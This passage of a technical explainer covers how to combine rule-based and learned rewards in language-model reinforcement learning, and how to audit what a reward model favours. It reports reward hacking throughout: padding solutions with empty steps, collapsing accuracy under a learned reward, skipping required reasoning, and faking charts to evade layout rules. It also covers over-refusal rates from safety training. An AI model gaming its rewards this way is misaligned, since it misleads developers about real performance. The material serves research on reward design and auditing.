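Stopping training early also limits the residual's effect on the policy. In an idealized form of training without a KL penalty, called natural policy gradient, the policy after time t is proportional to π_ref · exp(t · R_tot), so t has the same effect as 1/β does in training with the penalty. A residual that is active for a quarter of the training time has the same effect as one that is active throughout training with scores a quarter as large.

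DeepSeek limited the influence of its reward models by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final reinforcement learning stage, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's reason was that more steps with these rewards "may lead to reward hacking". In one run, the helpfulness reward model's score kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, declined.

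The time limit probably mattered more than the KL penalty. In the first reinforcement learning stage, the KL coefficient β was 0.001, and the final stage kept most of the same settings. At that value, a reward difference of 0.01 would multiply the odds of the higher-reward response by about 22,000 at the exact optimum, so the penalty by itself would hardly have restrained the policy.

DeepSeek doesn't report results for other cutoffs, so there is no evidence that 400 steps was the best choice. It also mostly used rules to score mathematics, code and logic prompts, and reward models to score general requests. The decline on Codeforces shows that a learned reward for one kind of prompt can harm performance on another. A cap based on each response's own explicit score would not account for this harm.

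A training duration that is safe for one model may be too long for another. When Fu and colleagues trained models with unshaped rewards, Gemma2-2B began to exploit the reward model after about 10,000 steps and the larger Gemma2-9B after about 1,500, though the learning rates may have differed. A developer setting a time limit should save checkpoints and test each with a measure that isn't part of the reward.

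### The caps on the four-response example

The table applies each device to the example at β = 0.3, using the formulas above. The row for the time limit assumes that the residual is active for 400/1,700 of the training time, the same fraction as in DeepSeek's training.

| Device | Pass rate (B) | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 27% | 71% |
| Clip at 2 | 85% | 8% |
| Clip at 0.5 | 92% | 0.06% |
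| Sigmoid of the difference from reference responses | 92% | 0.05% |
| Norm penalty that halves every residual score | 91% | 1.6% |
| Penalty for leaving π_E, with β₂ = 0.6 | 91% | 1.6% |
| Floor of 90% on the pass rate | 90% | 10% |
| Residual active for 24% of training | 92% | 0.1% |

The pass rates in the last six rows are nearly equal, but D's probability varies by a factor of about 200. A floor lets the residual use the whole allowance, so nearly every response that fails the verifier is D. A floor suits a developer who trusts the residual on responses that the rules don't penalize. A clip is safer for a developer who is worried about one extreme score.

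### Small bonuses that add up

Limiting the learned reward for each step doesn't limit the total if the policy can choose the number of steps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a reward for a correct answer plus a learned score for each step of the solution. The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, such steps earned between 0.12 and 0.20 each and the whole solution earned 146.42, while a correct answer was worth 1. Accuracy ended up lower than with the correctness reward alone.

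Gao and colleagues tested two fixes. One replaces each step's score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold, so steps that score at least η get zero and the rest get a negative reward. The other uses the difference between the scores of neighboring steps, so most of the scores cancel in the sum and padding a solution no longer increases its reward. Both stabilized training in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The threshold version limits the sum only from above, so a long solution can still accumulate a large penalty.

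*Stop Summation* (2025) proposes judging a solution by its worst step instead of by the sum of its step rewards. The size of the learned term still mattered. When the learned step rewards were doubled in a run that also used verifiable rewards, training collapsed at step 365.

Developers sometimes add a penalty for padding. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a solution that repeats itself without reaching the correct answer loses 0.3 points. But the learned judge that awards partial credit also decides what counts as repetition, so the penalty depends on the component it is supposed to restrain. A program can avoid this weakness by limiting the residual's sum over the whole response.

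### Rescaling that undoes a bound

Group normalization can completely cancel a cap on the residual when every response in a GRPO group gets the same explicit score. To prevent this, the developer has to apply the cap after dividing by the standard deviation or skip the division.

Changes to the KL penalty can have a similar effect. The odds bound exp(2ε/β) grows without limit as β approaches zero, so a developer who drops the penalty loses this guarantee. Some training runs regularly replace the reference policy with the current one, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps in its first stage. If each period between resets reaches its optimum, k periods can multiply the odds by up to exp(2εk/β), the same bound as for one period with β divided by k. Ackermann and colleagues found that such resets improved a summarization model, so resets may be worth using, but the developer should calculate the bound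 for the whole run.

### Caps that are too tight

A cap that keeps the residual from overriding the explicit term also keeps it from correcting that term's large mistakes. If the designer's reward wrongly scores one response more than 2ε above another, no residual between −ε and ε can reverse the ranking. Suppose D is a correct answer in a format that the verifier can't parse. Clipping the residual at 0.5 then leaves D with half a point while B gets a full point, and training makes D rarer than it would be without the clip.

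Selective penalties can also block corrections. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a small example in which one correction leads the policy to an option that people prefer to the reference policy's choice. The designer's reward already ranks those two options as people do, so the penalties discourage further changes, and the policy never tries the best option. Their method also failed in the tomato world when they replaced the designer's reward with a random network, because the random network had nothing worth preserving.

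To find out whether a cap is too tight, a developer can count the responses for which the residual reaches its limit and read a sample of them. If many are good responses that the rules scored too low, correcting the rules is safer than raising the cap, because a higher cap would also allow larger errors from the residual.

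## Letting explicit rules decide first

A gate restricts which comparisons the residual can influence, whereas a cap only limits the residual's size. A response that passes the rules always outranks one that fails, so the residual only orders responses that the rules leave tied. It still orders at least half of all pairs, because a pass/fail verifier can give the two responses different verdicts in at most half of them.

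### Separate ranges for passes and failures

HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), the method of Tao and colleagues, builds the gate into the scale of the reward. For each group of responses to one prompt, the program rescales the reward model's scores r to run from 0 to 1, separately for passes and failures:

u = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The reward is then

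−α + 2αu for a response that fails

(1 − β) + 2βu for a response that passes

In these formulas, β is half the width of the range of passing scores, not the KL penalty. Failures score between −α and α, and passes between 1 − β and 1 + β, so every pass outranks every failure if α + β < 1. The definition allows α and β each to be as large as 1, so it doesn't guarantee this ordering for all settings. Tao and colleagues set both to 0.05 on easily verified problems and 0.1 on the others, which leaves a gap of at least 0.8 between passes and failures.

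Because u depends on the rest of the group, the same correct answer can get 0.95 in one group and 1.05 in another. An auditor therefore can't recompute the residual for a single response without knowing the others in its group. The only passing response in a group always gets 1 − β, since its score is both the minimum and the maximum. The rescaling also stretches tiny differences between scores to the full width of the range.

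HERO also weights the prompts. If σ_u is the standard deviation of the reward model's raw scores in a group and σ̄ is its running average, the program multiplies every reward in the group by

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ_u − σ̄)))

The paper's main text gives w_min = 0.5, w_max = 2 and k = 5, while its appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6. Prompts on which the scores vary widely can therefore get 4 or 7.5 times the weight of prompts on which they barely vary, depending on which values are used. The reward model can't move a failure above a pass, but the gate doesn't limit how much the reward model affects which prompts the policy learns most from.

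A weight shared by the whole group cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it has an effect only if the code applies it after that division or skips the division. Tao and colleagues call the step "advantage reweighting", which suggests that they apply the weight to the advantages.

### HERO against its parts and against a weighted sum

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time. They tested it on four sets of problems that a program can check and two that need a language model as judge. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 48.2 on the first four sets and 47.1 on the other two.

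| Training problems | Tests | Verifier alone | Reward model alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily verified | Verifiable | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Easily verified | Hard to verify | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Verifiable | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Verifiable | 56.1 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 58.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |

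HERO had the best average in every row. It also had the best averages with OctoThinker-8B, a weaker model. On one of the hard-to-verify tests, however, it scored 28.4 with that model, below both the verifier alone (31.6) and the reward model alone (29.6). The eight seeds used for each score on the verifiable tests seem to vary the sampled answers and not the training run, so gaps of a point or two may be noise. The training problems were labeled "hard to verify" if a generated solution had failed the checker, so some of them were probably hard to solve rather than hard to verify.

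An alternative to a gate is a weighted sum of the verdict and the reward model's score. In the table below, the hard-to-verify column appears to cover only HardVerify-Math, one of the two tests, because its figures match that test's scores.

| Reward | Verifiable tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Sum, weight 0.1 on the verifier | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, weight 0.5 on the verifier | 58.7 | 61.4 |
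| Sum, weight 0.9 on the verifier | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO without prompt weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best weighted sum did about as well as the verifier alone, so adding the reward model this way gained almost nothing. HERO still did better than all three weighted sums without its prompt weights, which is the fairer comparison because the sums presumably had none.

With weight a on the verifier, a pass is certain to outrank a failure only if the reward model's scores span less than a/(1 − a), which is 1 point at a = 0.5 and 9 points at a = 0.9. This reward model's raw scores span more than 6 points even among correct answers. If they entered the sum unscaled, they could often override the verifier's result at a = 0.5. This doesn't readily explain why the sum that weighted the verifier most had the lowest verifiable score.

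The best width for the ranges depended on the training problems. With easily verified problems, α = 0.05 worked best and wider ranges added noise. With mixed problems, 0.1 or 0.2 worked better, and still wider ranges lowered performance slightly. Grading the failures helped more than grading the passes. A version that graded only the failures scored 61.4 on the verifiable tests and 68.4 on the hard one, against 59.4 and 62.2 for what seems to be the version that graded only the passes. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times larger changed the results little (62.8 and 71.4).

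The reward model needed the gate. When Tao and colleagues trained on its score alone, using problems whose solutions had failed the checker, the average score rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from about 75% to almost zero. The reward-model results in the main comparison include a MATH500 score of 79.6 for similar training data, so they must come from before such a collapse or from other runs.

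### Correct answers that the verifier rejects

When a verifier gates the reward, the residual can't correct the verifier's mistakes. Tao and colleagues tested rule-based checkers on hard-to-check problems, and the best one, a version of a program called math_verify, missed nearly a third of the correct answers. Another version recognized only 38.6% of the correct answers. It rejected one made up of two lists, apparently because the lists came in the opposite order. The paper mentions both versions in connection with training, so an auditor would need to know which one ran.

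Suppose three responses in a group of eight pass, four are wrong, and one is correct but in a format that the verifier rejects. With the verifier alone, the rejected correct answer has an advantage of −0.77. Under HERO with α = β = 0.05, if the reward model ranks it first among the failures, its advantage is −0.67, so training still makes it less likely.

If all eight responses fail, the top-ranked failure gets an advantage of about +1.5, because rescaling within the group enlarges the small differences in reward. The reward model can therefore give a positive advantage to a correct answer that the rules rejected only when nothing else in the group passes. In that case, it can just as easily give one to a wrong answer that it scores too highly.

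The damage depends on the kind of mistake the checker makes. If it never accepts a wrong answer, the gate never puts a wrong answer above a correct one that passed. The gate only favors correct answers in a format the checker can read, and the policy can often learn that format easily. But some problems have answers that the checker can't read in any format. Every group fails on those problems, so the reward model alone determines what the policy learns, as in the run that collapsed.

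Suppose the responses in the four-response example form a single group. At a KL penalty of 0.3 and α = β = 0.05, training on the gated reward gives B a probability of 92% and D about 0.015%. This is close to the result of deleting the residual, and it is good only if D is a wrong answer.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a language model to check rejected answers. One large open model reached 95.24% agreement on 168 test cases, and the choice of checker mattered most on data that was hard to verify. But a learned checker is part of the residual, so using one makes the gate itself opaque. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that language-model training is robust to erroneous rewards. If so, a moderate number of rejected answers may do less harm than these counts suggest.

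### The sigmoid combination in Qwen2.5-Math

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, had already used a simpler formula with the same ordering:

r = sigmoid(0.5 · r_m) + (r_v − 1)

Here r_m is the reward model's score and r_v is the verifier's verdict, 0 or 1. The sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1, so responses that pass score between 0 and 1, and responses that fail score between −1 and 0. Every pass therefore outranks every failure, whatever the settings.

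The two ranges touch, however, so a pass can score only slightly higher than a failure. A pass with r_m = −6 scores 0.05 and a failure with r_m = 6 scores −0.05, a gap of 0.1, while two passes with those same reward model scores differ by 0.9. If half the responses pass and the sigmoid values are spread evenly and independently of the verdict, the residual accounts for 25% of the variance in reward. Under HERO with α = β = 0.05 and the same assumptions, it accounts for about 0.3%.

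This difference can determine whether training encourages or discourages a passing response. Suppose six of eight responses pass and the sigmoid values average 0.5. The group's mean reward is then 0.25, so a pass that scores 0.05 has a negative advantage and training discourages it, even though it outranks every failure. With HERO's narrow ranges, every pass in a group of eight has a positive advantage unless all eight pass.

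Yang and colleagues selected problems on which the verifier's verdicts were likely to vary and so provide a training signal. They sampled eight responses per problem from earlier models and kept only the 66,000 problems with two to five correct responses. Training then used groups of 32 responses. At a pass rate of 25%, fewer than one group in 5,000 would receive the same verdict on every response. At 96%, which an improving policy might reach on some problems, about 27% would. They set the coefficient to 0.5 in all their experiments, so their results provide no evidence on how much influence the reward model should have.

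Their reward model was trained on groups of six responses to score correct answers above incorrect ones. Its training included no comparisons between two correct answers, but those are the only comparisons it makes among responses that pass the gate. Its preferences there are therefore a by-product of whatever features helped it predict correctness. The same probably holds for the reward model in HERO, which was also trained on problems with checkable answers. Tao and colleagues report that this model separated passes from failures well in most groups, with a median AUROC of 0.92, but that figure doesn't measure how well it ranks answers with the same verdict.

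### Rule Based Rewards

A gate suits a single pass-or-fail check. Safety policies usually have many graded rules, some of which depend on the request. For these, Mu and colleagues fitted the rules' weights so that the total reward would rank examples correctly. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used such rewards since the launch of GPT-4.

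The method starts with propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". A language model grades each proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature φ_i. The policy's designers sort requests into three kinds: refuse briefly, decline with empathy (for requests about self-harm), or comply. For each kind, they specify which propositions an ideal response should satisfy. Five more features give the probabilities that the response falls into classes such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content".

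The total is a helpfulness reward model's score plus a linear rule score:

R_tot = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_rm is the residual, and N is between 18 and 23, depending on the kind of request. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues prompted a model to write four responses to each of 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and one response with the disallowed content. The rules determine the correct order. The weights then minimize the average hinge loss over all pairs in which response a should outrank response b:

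max(0, 1 + R_tot(b) − R_tot(a))

The loss is zero once *a* leads by at least 1 point, so larger leads do not reduce it further. Mu and colleagues also penalized large weights as strongly as they could without raising the error rate on held-out examples. OpenAI explains that the rules should not affect the total more than necessary, so that the reward model can still guide qualities such as writing style.

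Because R_rm is inside the loss, the fit compensates for the mistakes of one particular reward model. When Mu and colleagues fitted rules around another reward model, which favored refusing, the trained policy's refusal rate on safe requests was about 16 percentage points lower than without the rules. Replacing the reward model therefore means refitting the weights. Refitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per kind of request are enough.

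### The error rate before training

Some errors in the combined reward can be detected before any policy trains on it. Mu and colleagues counted how often a flawed response outscored the ideal one on held-out synthetic examples. With their largest grader, this error rate was 0.3% when the ideal response was a brief refusal, 0.5% when it was an empathetic refusal and 1.5% when it was an answer. With the smallest grader, the rates were 5%, 23% and 33%. The helpfulness model alone barely separated the scores of ideal refusals from those of disallowed content.

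The check leaves out pairs in which both responses are flawed, so it would miss a reward that prefers disallowed content to a clumsy refusal. It also takes the correct order from the rules, so a low error rate means the total reward agrees with the rules, not necessarily with people's judgments.

### What the rules and the reward model each added

Members of the team labeled responses without knowing which model wrote them. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two columns.

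| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules scored 5.4 F1 points higher than the human data but only 1.3 points higher than doing nothing about safety, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. F1 weights the two kinds of failure equally, and a developer who cared mostly about disallowed content would prefer the human-data model.

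In the first attempt with the human data, annotators included an example of a bad refusal for only a third of the safe requests, and the trained policy refused every safe request in the evaluation. The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. Mu and colleagues added refusals to the examples by hand before making the comparison above.

They also ablated the residual directly, in a smaller policy and on only part of the data, by removing the reward model's score from safety-related prompts. F1 fell from 94.1 to 92.7. Judging by the paper's text, two headings in the appendix table seem to be swapped. If so, refusals of safe requests rose from 6.3% to 8.7%, while disallowed content barely changed. The reward model may therefore have slightly limited the unnecessary refusals caused by the rules, but the difference is close to the noise.

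When hand-set rule weights are small, the residual can easily outweigh the rules. With weights between −1 and 1 on the five classes, only 2.9% of refusals had the ideal style. Multiplying all the weights by 10 raised this to 67.5%, and fitted weights reached 76.7%. The hand-set versions produced less disallowed content than the fitted one but refused more safe requests.

### From synthetic examples to the policy's own responses

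Fitted weights guarantee the order of responses only on the examples used to fit them. Suppose the reward model scores bad responses at most 2 points above the ideal one on those examples. A rule difference of 3 points then brings the loss to zero. If training later produces a bad response that the reward model scores 5 points above the ideal one, its total score is 2 points higher than the ideal response's. At a KL penalty of 0.3, its odds relative to the ideal response grow by a factor of 786, as D's did relative to B.

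The policy can find responses with flaws that no proposition describes, or responses that the grader misjudges. The grader agreed with human labels 93.6% of the time on a small test set, but only 82.9% of the time on whether a response was complete and accurate. Synthetic examples are unlikely to include either kind of response, because a prompted model wrote the examples to show flaws that the designers had already listed.

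Bounding the reward model's scores between −ε and ε would make the fit more like a gate, because scores in that range can't reverse a rule difference of more than 2ε. The grader would still make mistakes. Developers can catch some of these by having people rank responses from saved checkpoints, measuring the error rate again against those rankings, and adding the misranked pairs to the fit.

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid fitted weights, which they argue often carry over poorly to new datasets. They weight each rule in proportion to exp(−H/2), where H is the entropy of its ratings, a measure of how evenly the ratings spread over the possible values. Among ten safety rules, those with higher entropy agreed less with human preferences, with a correlation of −0.96 on one dataset. The weights need no preference labels, but they don't account for the reward model's scale, so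 they couldn't ensure that the rules prevail in a hybrid reward.

### Hybrid rewards in 2026

Current systems often send each prompt to the kind of reward that suits it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training NVIDIA's open models on verifiable tasks and human preferences together, with each environment's responses scored by its own verifier or reward model. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a router chooses rules, a rubric or both, and a language model judges the response if a rule fails to run. An auditor of such a system should count these failures, since each one moves a decision from the explicit term to the residual.

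Routing each prompt to either rules or the learned residual makes the residual's share easy to state for each prompt. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, use rules for verifiable answers and a learned score for open-ended ones when training a model that reads images. The learned score supplies the whole accuracy reward on the 5,000 open-ended examples, which are 24% of the 21,192 training examples, and none of it on the rest. These shares don't measure how far the behavior learned on one kind of prompt spreads to the other.

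Other systems combine signals or keep them in separate models. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, reward models that output a number, and language models that write evaluations. It describes the numerical reward models as steadier but easier to exploit, and the written evaluations as more robust but noisier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains a separate expert for each domain, using reward models tailored to that domain, and then trains one model to imitate all the experts. The residual's influence on the experts passes to the final model, so an auditor has to examine the experts' rewards too.

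Vetoes are also common. *Step 3.5 Flash* gives zero reward to fabricated citations, overconfident claims and mixed languages. *Trust Your Memory* (2026) tested a veto in a small model that controls smart homes. Replacing the veto design with a plain sum lowered overall accuracy from 61.95% to 57.33%, although accuracy on one of the three task types rose slightly.

Few of these descriptions give any balance between the terms. *CogEvol* (2026), on generating teaching materials, is a welcome exception. Its reward for slides is

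0.6 × (score from a model that looks at the slide) + 0.4 × (score from layout rules)

with both scores between 0 and 5. But these are weights, not shares. If the two scores are uncorrelated and vary equally, the model's score supplies 69% of the variance in reward. If the rule score varies only a fifth as much, the figure is 98%. Something like this seems to have happened, because the developers found a bug in the rules whose repair finally gave them enough signal to constrain the layout. None of these reports appears to publish a measured share of the variance, the advantage or the behavior.

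Letting a model choose the weights doesn't seem to help much. *RUBAS* (2026) compared weights that a judge set for each task with one fixed set. The fixed weights were 0.1 to 3.0 points better on safety across three models and within 1 point on usefulness. Fixed weights are also easier to audit.

### When to use a gate and when to fit weights

A gate is the better choice when passing the check matters more than anything the reward model could add, and the check almost never accepts a bad response. Before relying on a gate, a developer should read the failed responses with the highest residual scores, separately for each type of prompt. A few correct answers among them, rejected for odd formats, are tolerable if the policy can learn the accepted format. If no response to a prompt passes, the developer needs a better checker, or a capped reward model that they openly treat as the whole reward.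 Narrow reward ranges for passing and failing responses, with a clear gap between them as in HERO, are safer than ranges that touch.

Fitted weights make more sense when there are many graded rules and none of them should always win. The examples used to fit the weights should include responses from partly trained policies. The reward model's scores should also have a fixed bound, because otherwise a high enough score could outweigh the rules even when the weights are well tuned.

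Neither method works if the rules reward the wrong thing. A gate would prevent the reward model from correcting the rules, and a hinge loss would fit the total reward to their mistakes while the measured error rate was zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a likely case. Training on rubrics made a model's answers to science questions more complete, and one language model preferred them to the answers from before training in 262 of 300 pairs. In the pairs that the new answers won, at most 1% of them passed a redundancy check, compared with 35–42% of the earlier answers. A second judge did not rate the added completeness as worth the extra length.

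Programs that check answers can have the same weakness. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) describes medical models that earned the reward for a correct answer while skipping the reasoning they were supposed to show. Tarek and Beheshti added penalties for this, but one of them uses a neural network to measure how closely the reasoning resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is", which puts an opaque component into the explicit term. *CogEvol* describes five versions of its layout rules, each closing a loophole the policy had found. In one case, the model had drawn fake charts out of styled text to avoid the rules for real ones.

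A developer can test the rules by showing people pairs of responses that the rules score very differently, hiding the scores, and asking which response is better. If people often disagree with the rules, the rules need rewriting before the developer decides how much weight to give them.

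## Finding out what the residual rewards

An auditor can also study the residual by reading pairs of responses. The auditor collects the pairs that R_exp and R_tot rank in opposite orders, adds the pairs that R_exp ties but R_tot does not, and looks for what the responses R_tot prefers have in common.

The pairs should come from both the reference policy and the optimized policy. In the four-response example, 0.06% of random pairs from the reference policy compare B with D, while 38% of pairs from the policy trained at β = 0.3 do. An auditor who read 100 pairs from each policy would probably find no reversed pairs from the reference policy and about 38 from the optimized one. But if training has already given every response the same style, the auditor can't learn from the optimized policy's pairs that the residual rewards that style. Pairing one response from each policy avoids this problem.

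### Testing named features

It is easy to imagine patterns when reading many responses, so the auditor should measure them without knowing which response won. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied 257 pairs in which an edit to five reward models had changed the winner. They asked a language model to rate how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10, without telling it which response had won. The new winners averaged 3.29 and the old ones 2.40. An auditor can collect the same kind of ratings for length, confidence or agreement with the user on the pairs that the residual reverses.

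Such a comparison finds only correlations. If winning responses are longer, the residual may be rewarding thoroughness rather than length. A better test is to change one feature of a response, keep the rest the same, and record the change in R_res. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, which lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. To test agreement with the user, they added a wrong suggestion to questions that each reward model otherwise got right. The models then favored the suggested answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

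The direction of a bias can differ between reward models. When Fein and colleagues had correct math solutions rewritten at more than twice the length, the oldest model ranked them above wrong solutions 83.7% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the short versions. The four newer models did worse on the long versions, and one fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. An auditor therefore can't assume that a residual rewards length because other reward models do.

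Software can also propose the features. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 pairs that a reward model had scored, filtered them with counterfactual tests, and found six likely flaws, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the human comparisons in RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. Apologetic refusals strongly predicted the preferred response to safety prompts, and formatted headers mattered for factual questions. For prompts with precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. The paper notes that this could mean either that no surface feature matters or that the search couldn't express the one that does.

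Testing 95 useless features at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five false discoveries, so the auditor should confirm each feature on new pairs before acting on it.

### ARGO's rubrics

At OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, automated the search with reinforcement learning. In their method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), a language model writes candidate rubrics, each with criteria and a scoring scheme. A second language model, the judge, compares pairs of responses using each rubric. Training rewards the writer for rubrics that bring the judge's preferences close to the reward model's, by minimizing the average of

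KL( P_RM(y₁ preferred to y₂) ‖ P_judge(y₁ preferred to y₂ | rubric) )

The judge's weights never change, and each round's attempts go into the writer's next prompt. To audit a residual, one would compute P_RM from differences in R_res alone, so that the rubric doesn't just repeat the explicit rules.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two chat reward models. One learned from a general population similar to ChatGPT's users (Population A), and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better (Population B). The rubric for A favored responses that accepted the user's premise, sounded confident and delivered something concrete, such as code or a list. It called concrete deliverables "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The rubric for B penalized long menus of options, invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. The two populations also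 saw different prompts and responses, so the contrast doesn't reflect taste alone.

For Population A, the best-matching rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs when ARGO trained on the reward model's labels, and about 64% when it trained on people's original choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in the human data. But they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model, and if they used that definition for both figures, training on the reward model's labels had a built-in advantage.

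Guessing would give 50% agreement, so a rubric with 76% agreement is far from a complete description. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the earlier formula for the flip rate converts 24% disagreement into a correlation of 0.73. The rubric then explains about 53% of the variance in reward among responses to the same prompt, and the optimized policy may depend mostly on the other 47%.

Only some of the possible causes of the remaining disagreement matter to an audit. The judge may be inconsistent, which the auditor can check by running it twice on the same pairs. The reward model may also score the two responses almost equally, so that a tiny error reverses their order. The auditor should read the pairs where the reward model scores one response much higher and the judge chooses the other, because in those pairs the reward model may be using a criterion that the rubric lacks.

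Sodhi and colleagues list two limits of ARGO. It learns a single rubric for each domain, which is too coarse when different kinds of request need different standards. They also don't know whether removing a criterion from a rubric and training a policy on the edited version would remove the behavior. A rubric can also match the reward model well even if the model doesn't use every criterion, since one criterion can stand in for another that usually accompanies it. The matched-pair tests above can check the criteria one at a time.

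### Sparse autoencoders and scorecards

With access to the reward model's weights, an auditor can look inside it. While reading a response, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations h as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

f = TopK( W(h − b) )

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + b

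The matrix W and the offset b are learned. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, so only a few of the M features are active at once. Each d_i is feature i's direction in activation space. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. People or a language model then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

Most reward models compute the final score with a linear head, r = w·h + c. Substituting the reconstruction gives

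r = f₁(w·d₁) + … + f_M(w·d_M) + w·(h − ĥ) + constant

The score becomes a sum of one term for each active feature and an error term w·(h − ĥ). The factor w·d_i is the same for every response, so its sign determines whether feature i raises or lowers the reward.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid the error term by building the reward model around the features. They first train an autoencoder on activations from halfway through a Llama model run on ordinary web text. They then discard the layers above that point and train a linear head directly on f, so that the reward is exactly w₁f₁ + … + w_M f_M. While training the head, they also train the layers below but keep the encoder fixed. When built from an 8-billion-parameter model, their reward model, SARM, has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any response.

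This model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, and the best of the twelve comparison models scored 72.5, so using an exact scorecard did not reduce accuracy in this comparison. Replacing the pretrained encoder with random numbers lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features helped. Training the autoencoder on every token instead of only the last token of each sentence gave a score of 71.5.

The scorecard is only as reliable as its labels, which a language model wrote. The texts that activate a feature labeled "Ethical considerations" include an offer to answer further questions. Those that activate a feature labeled "Derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. These features can therefore respond to content that their labels don't describe, similar to the leakage in labeled components. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some features have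 unclear meanings.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, don't need the reward model at all. They start with responses from a policy before and after reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they mix one response from the trained policy with four from the original policy and train a network R to pick out the trained policy's response:

P(response i came from the trained policy) = exp(R(x,y_i)) / Σ_j exp(R(x,y_j))

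The formula for π* implies that the best R equals R_tot/β plus a constant for each prompt. An auditor who knows β can subtract R_exp/β to estimate the residual.

Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on five reward models they had used to train policies. The rank correlation between the rebuilt reward and the real one ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 in their table, although the introduction gives at least 0.89 for all five. The two rewards ranked 84% to 88% of pairs the same way. New policies trained on the rebuilt rewards won between 45.8% and 49.2% of comparisons with the original trained policies, so the two sets of policies performed almost equally well.

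They then made a scorecard with a sparse autoencoder, adding a penalty for errors in the score itself. To find harmful features, they used a small set of responses known to have earned a high reward through a particular flaw. They counted a feature as suspicious if its contribution to the reward on these examples was more than two standard deviations above its usual level. For a policy that had learned to write too much, 22 features met this test, covering elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

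Removing the suspicious features from the rebuilt reward and continuing to train the policy reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 10.8%. Subtracting their contribution instead, which made it a penalty, reduced these refusals to 8.2%. Appropriate refusals of harmful requests rose slightly in both cases. This is direct evidence that editing a scorecard can change a policy's behavior. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature and found that rewards for safe responses rose while other rewards barely moved, but they did not train a policy on the edited reward.

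SARM is useful mainly to a developer who hasn't trained the reward model yet. IR³ suits an outside auditor with a finished policy, but it needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of a flaw, so someone has to suspect the flaw first.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, find features without labeled flaws by comparing the preferred and rejected responses in a set of preference data. They rank each feature by

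s_i = (a_i⁺ − a_i⁻) / (a_i⁺ + a_i⁻ + C)

where a_i⁺ and a_i⁻ are the feature's total activation on preferred and rejected responses, and C keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. An auditor could apply the same formula to the pairs that the residual reverses, with the new winners in place of the preferred responses.

### What an entry on the scorecard predicts

An entry on a scorecard is the amount a feature adds to the score. It may not predict how much the score changes when something earlier in the network changes. In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, Nadaf (2026) measured both quantities on two open models. The score splits exactly into contributions from the input and 64 parts of the network. For each part, Nadaf swapped the activations between a preferred and a rejected response and recorded how much the score changed.

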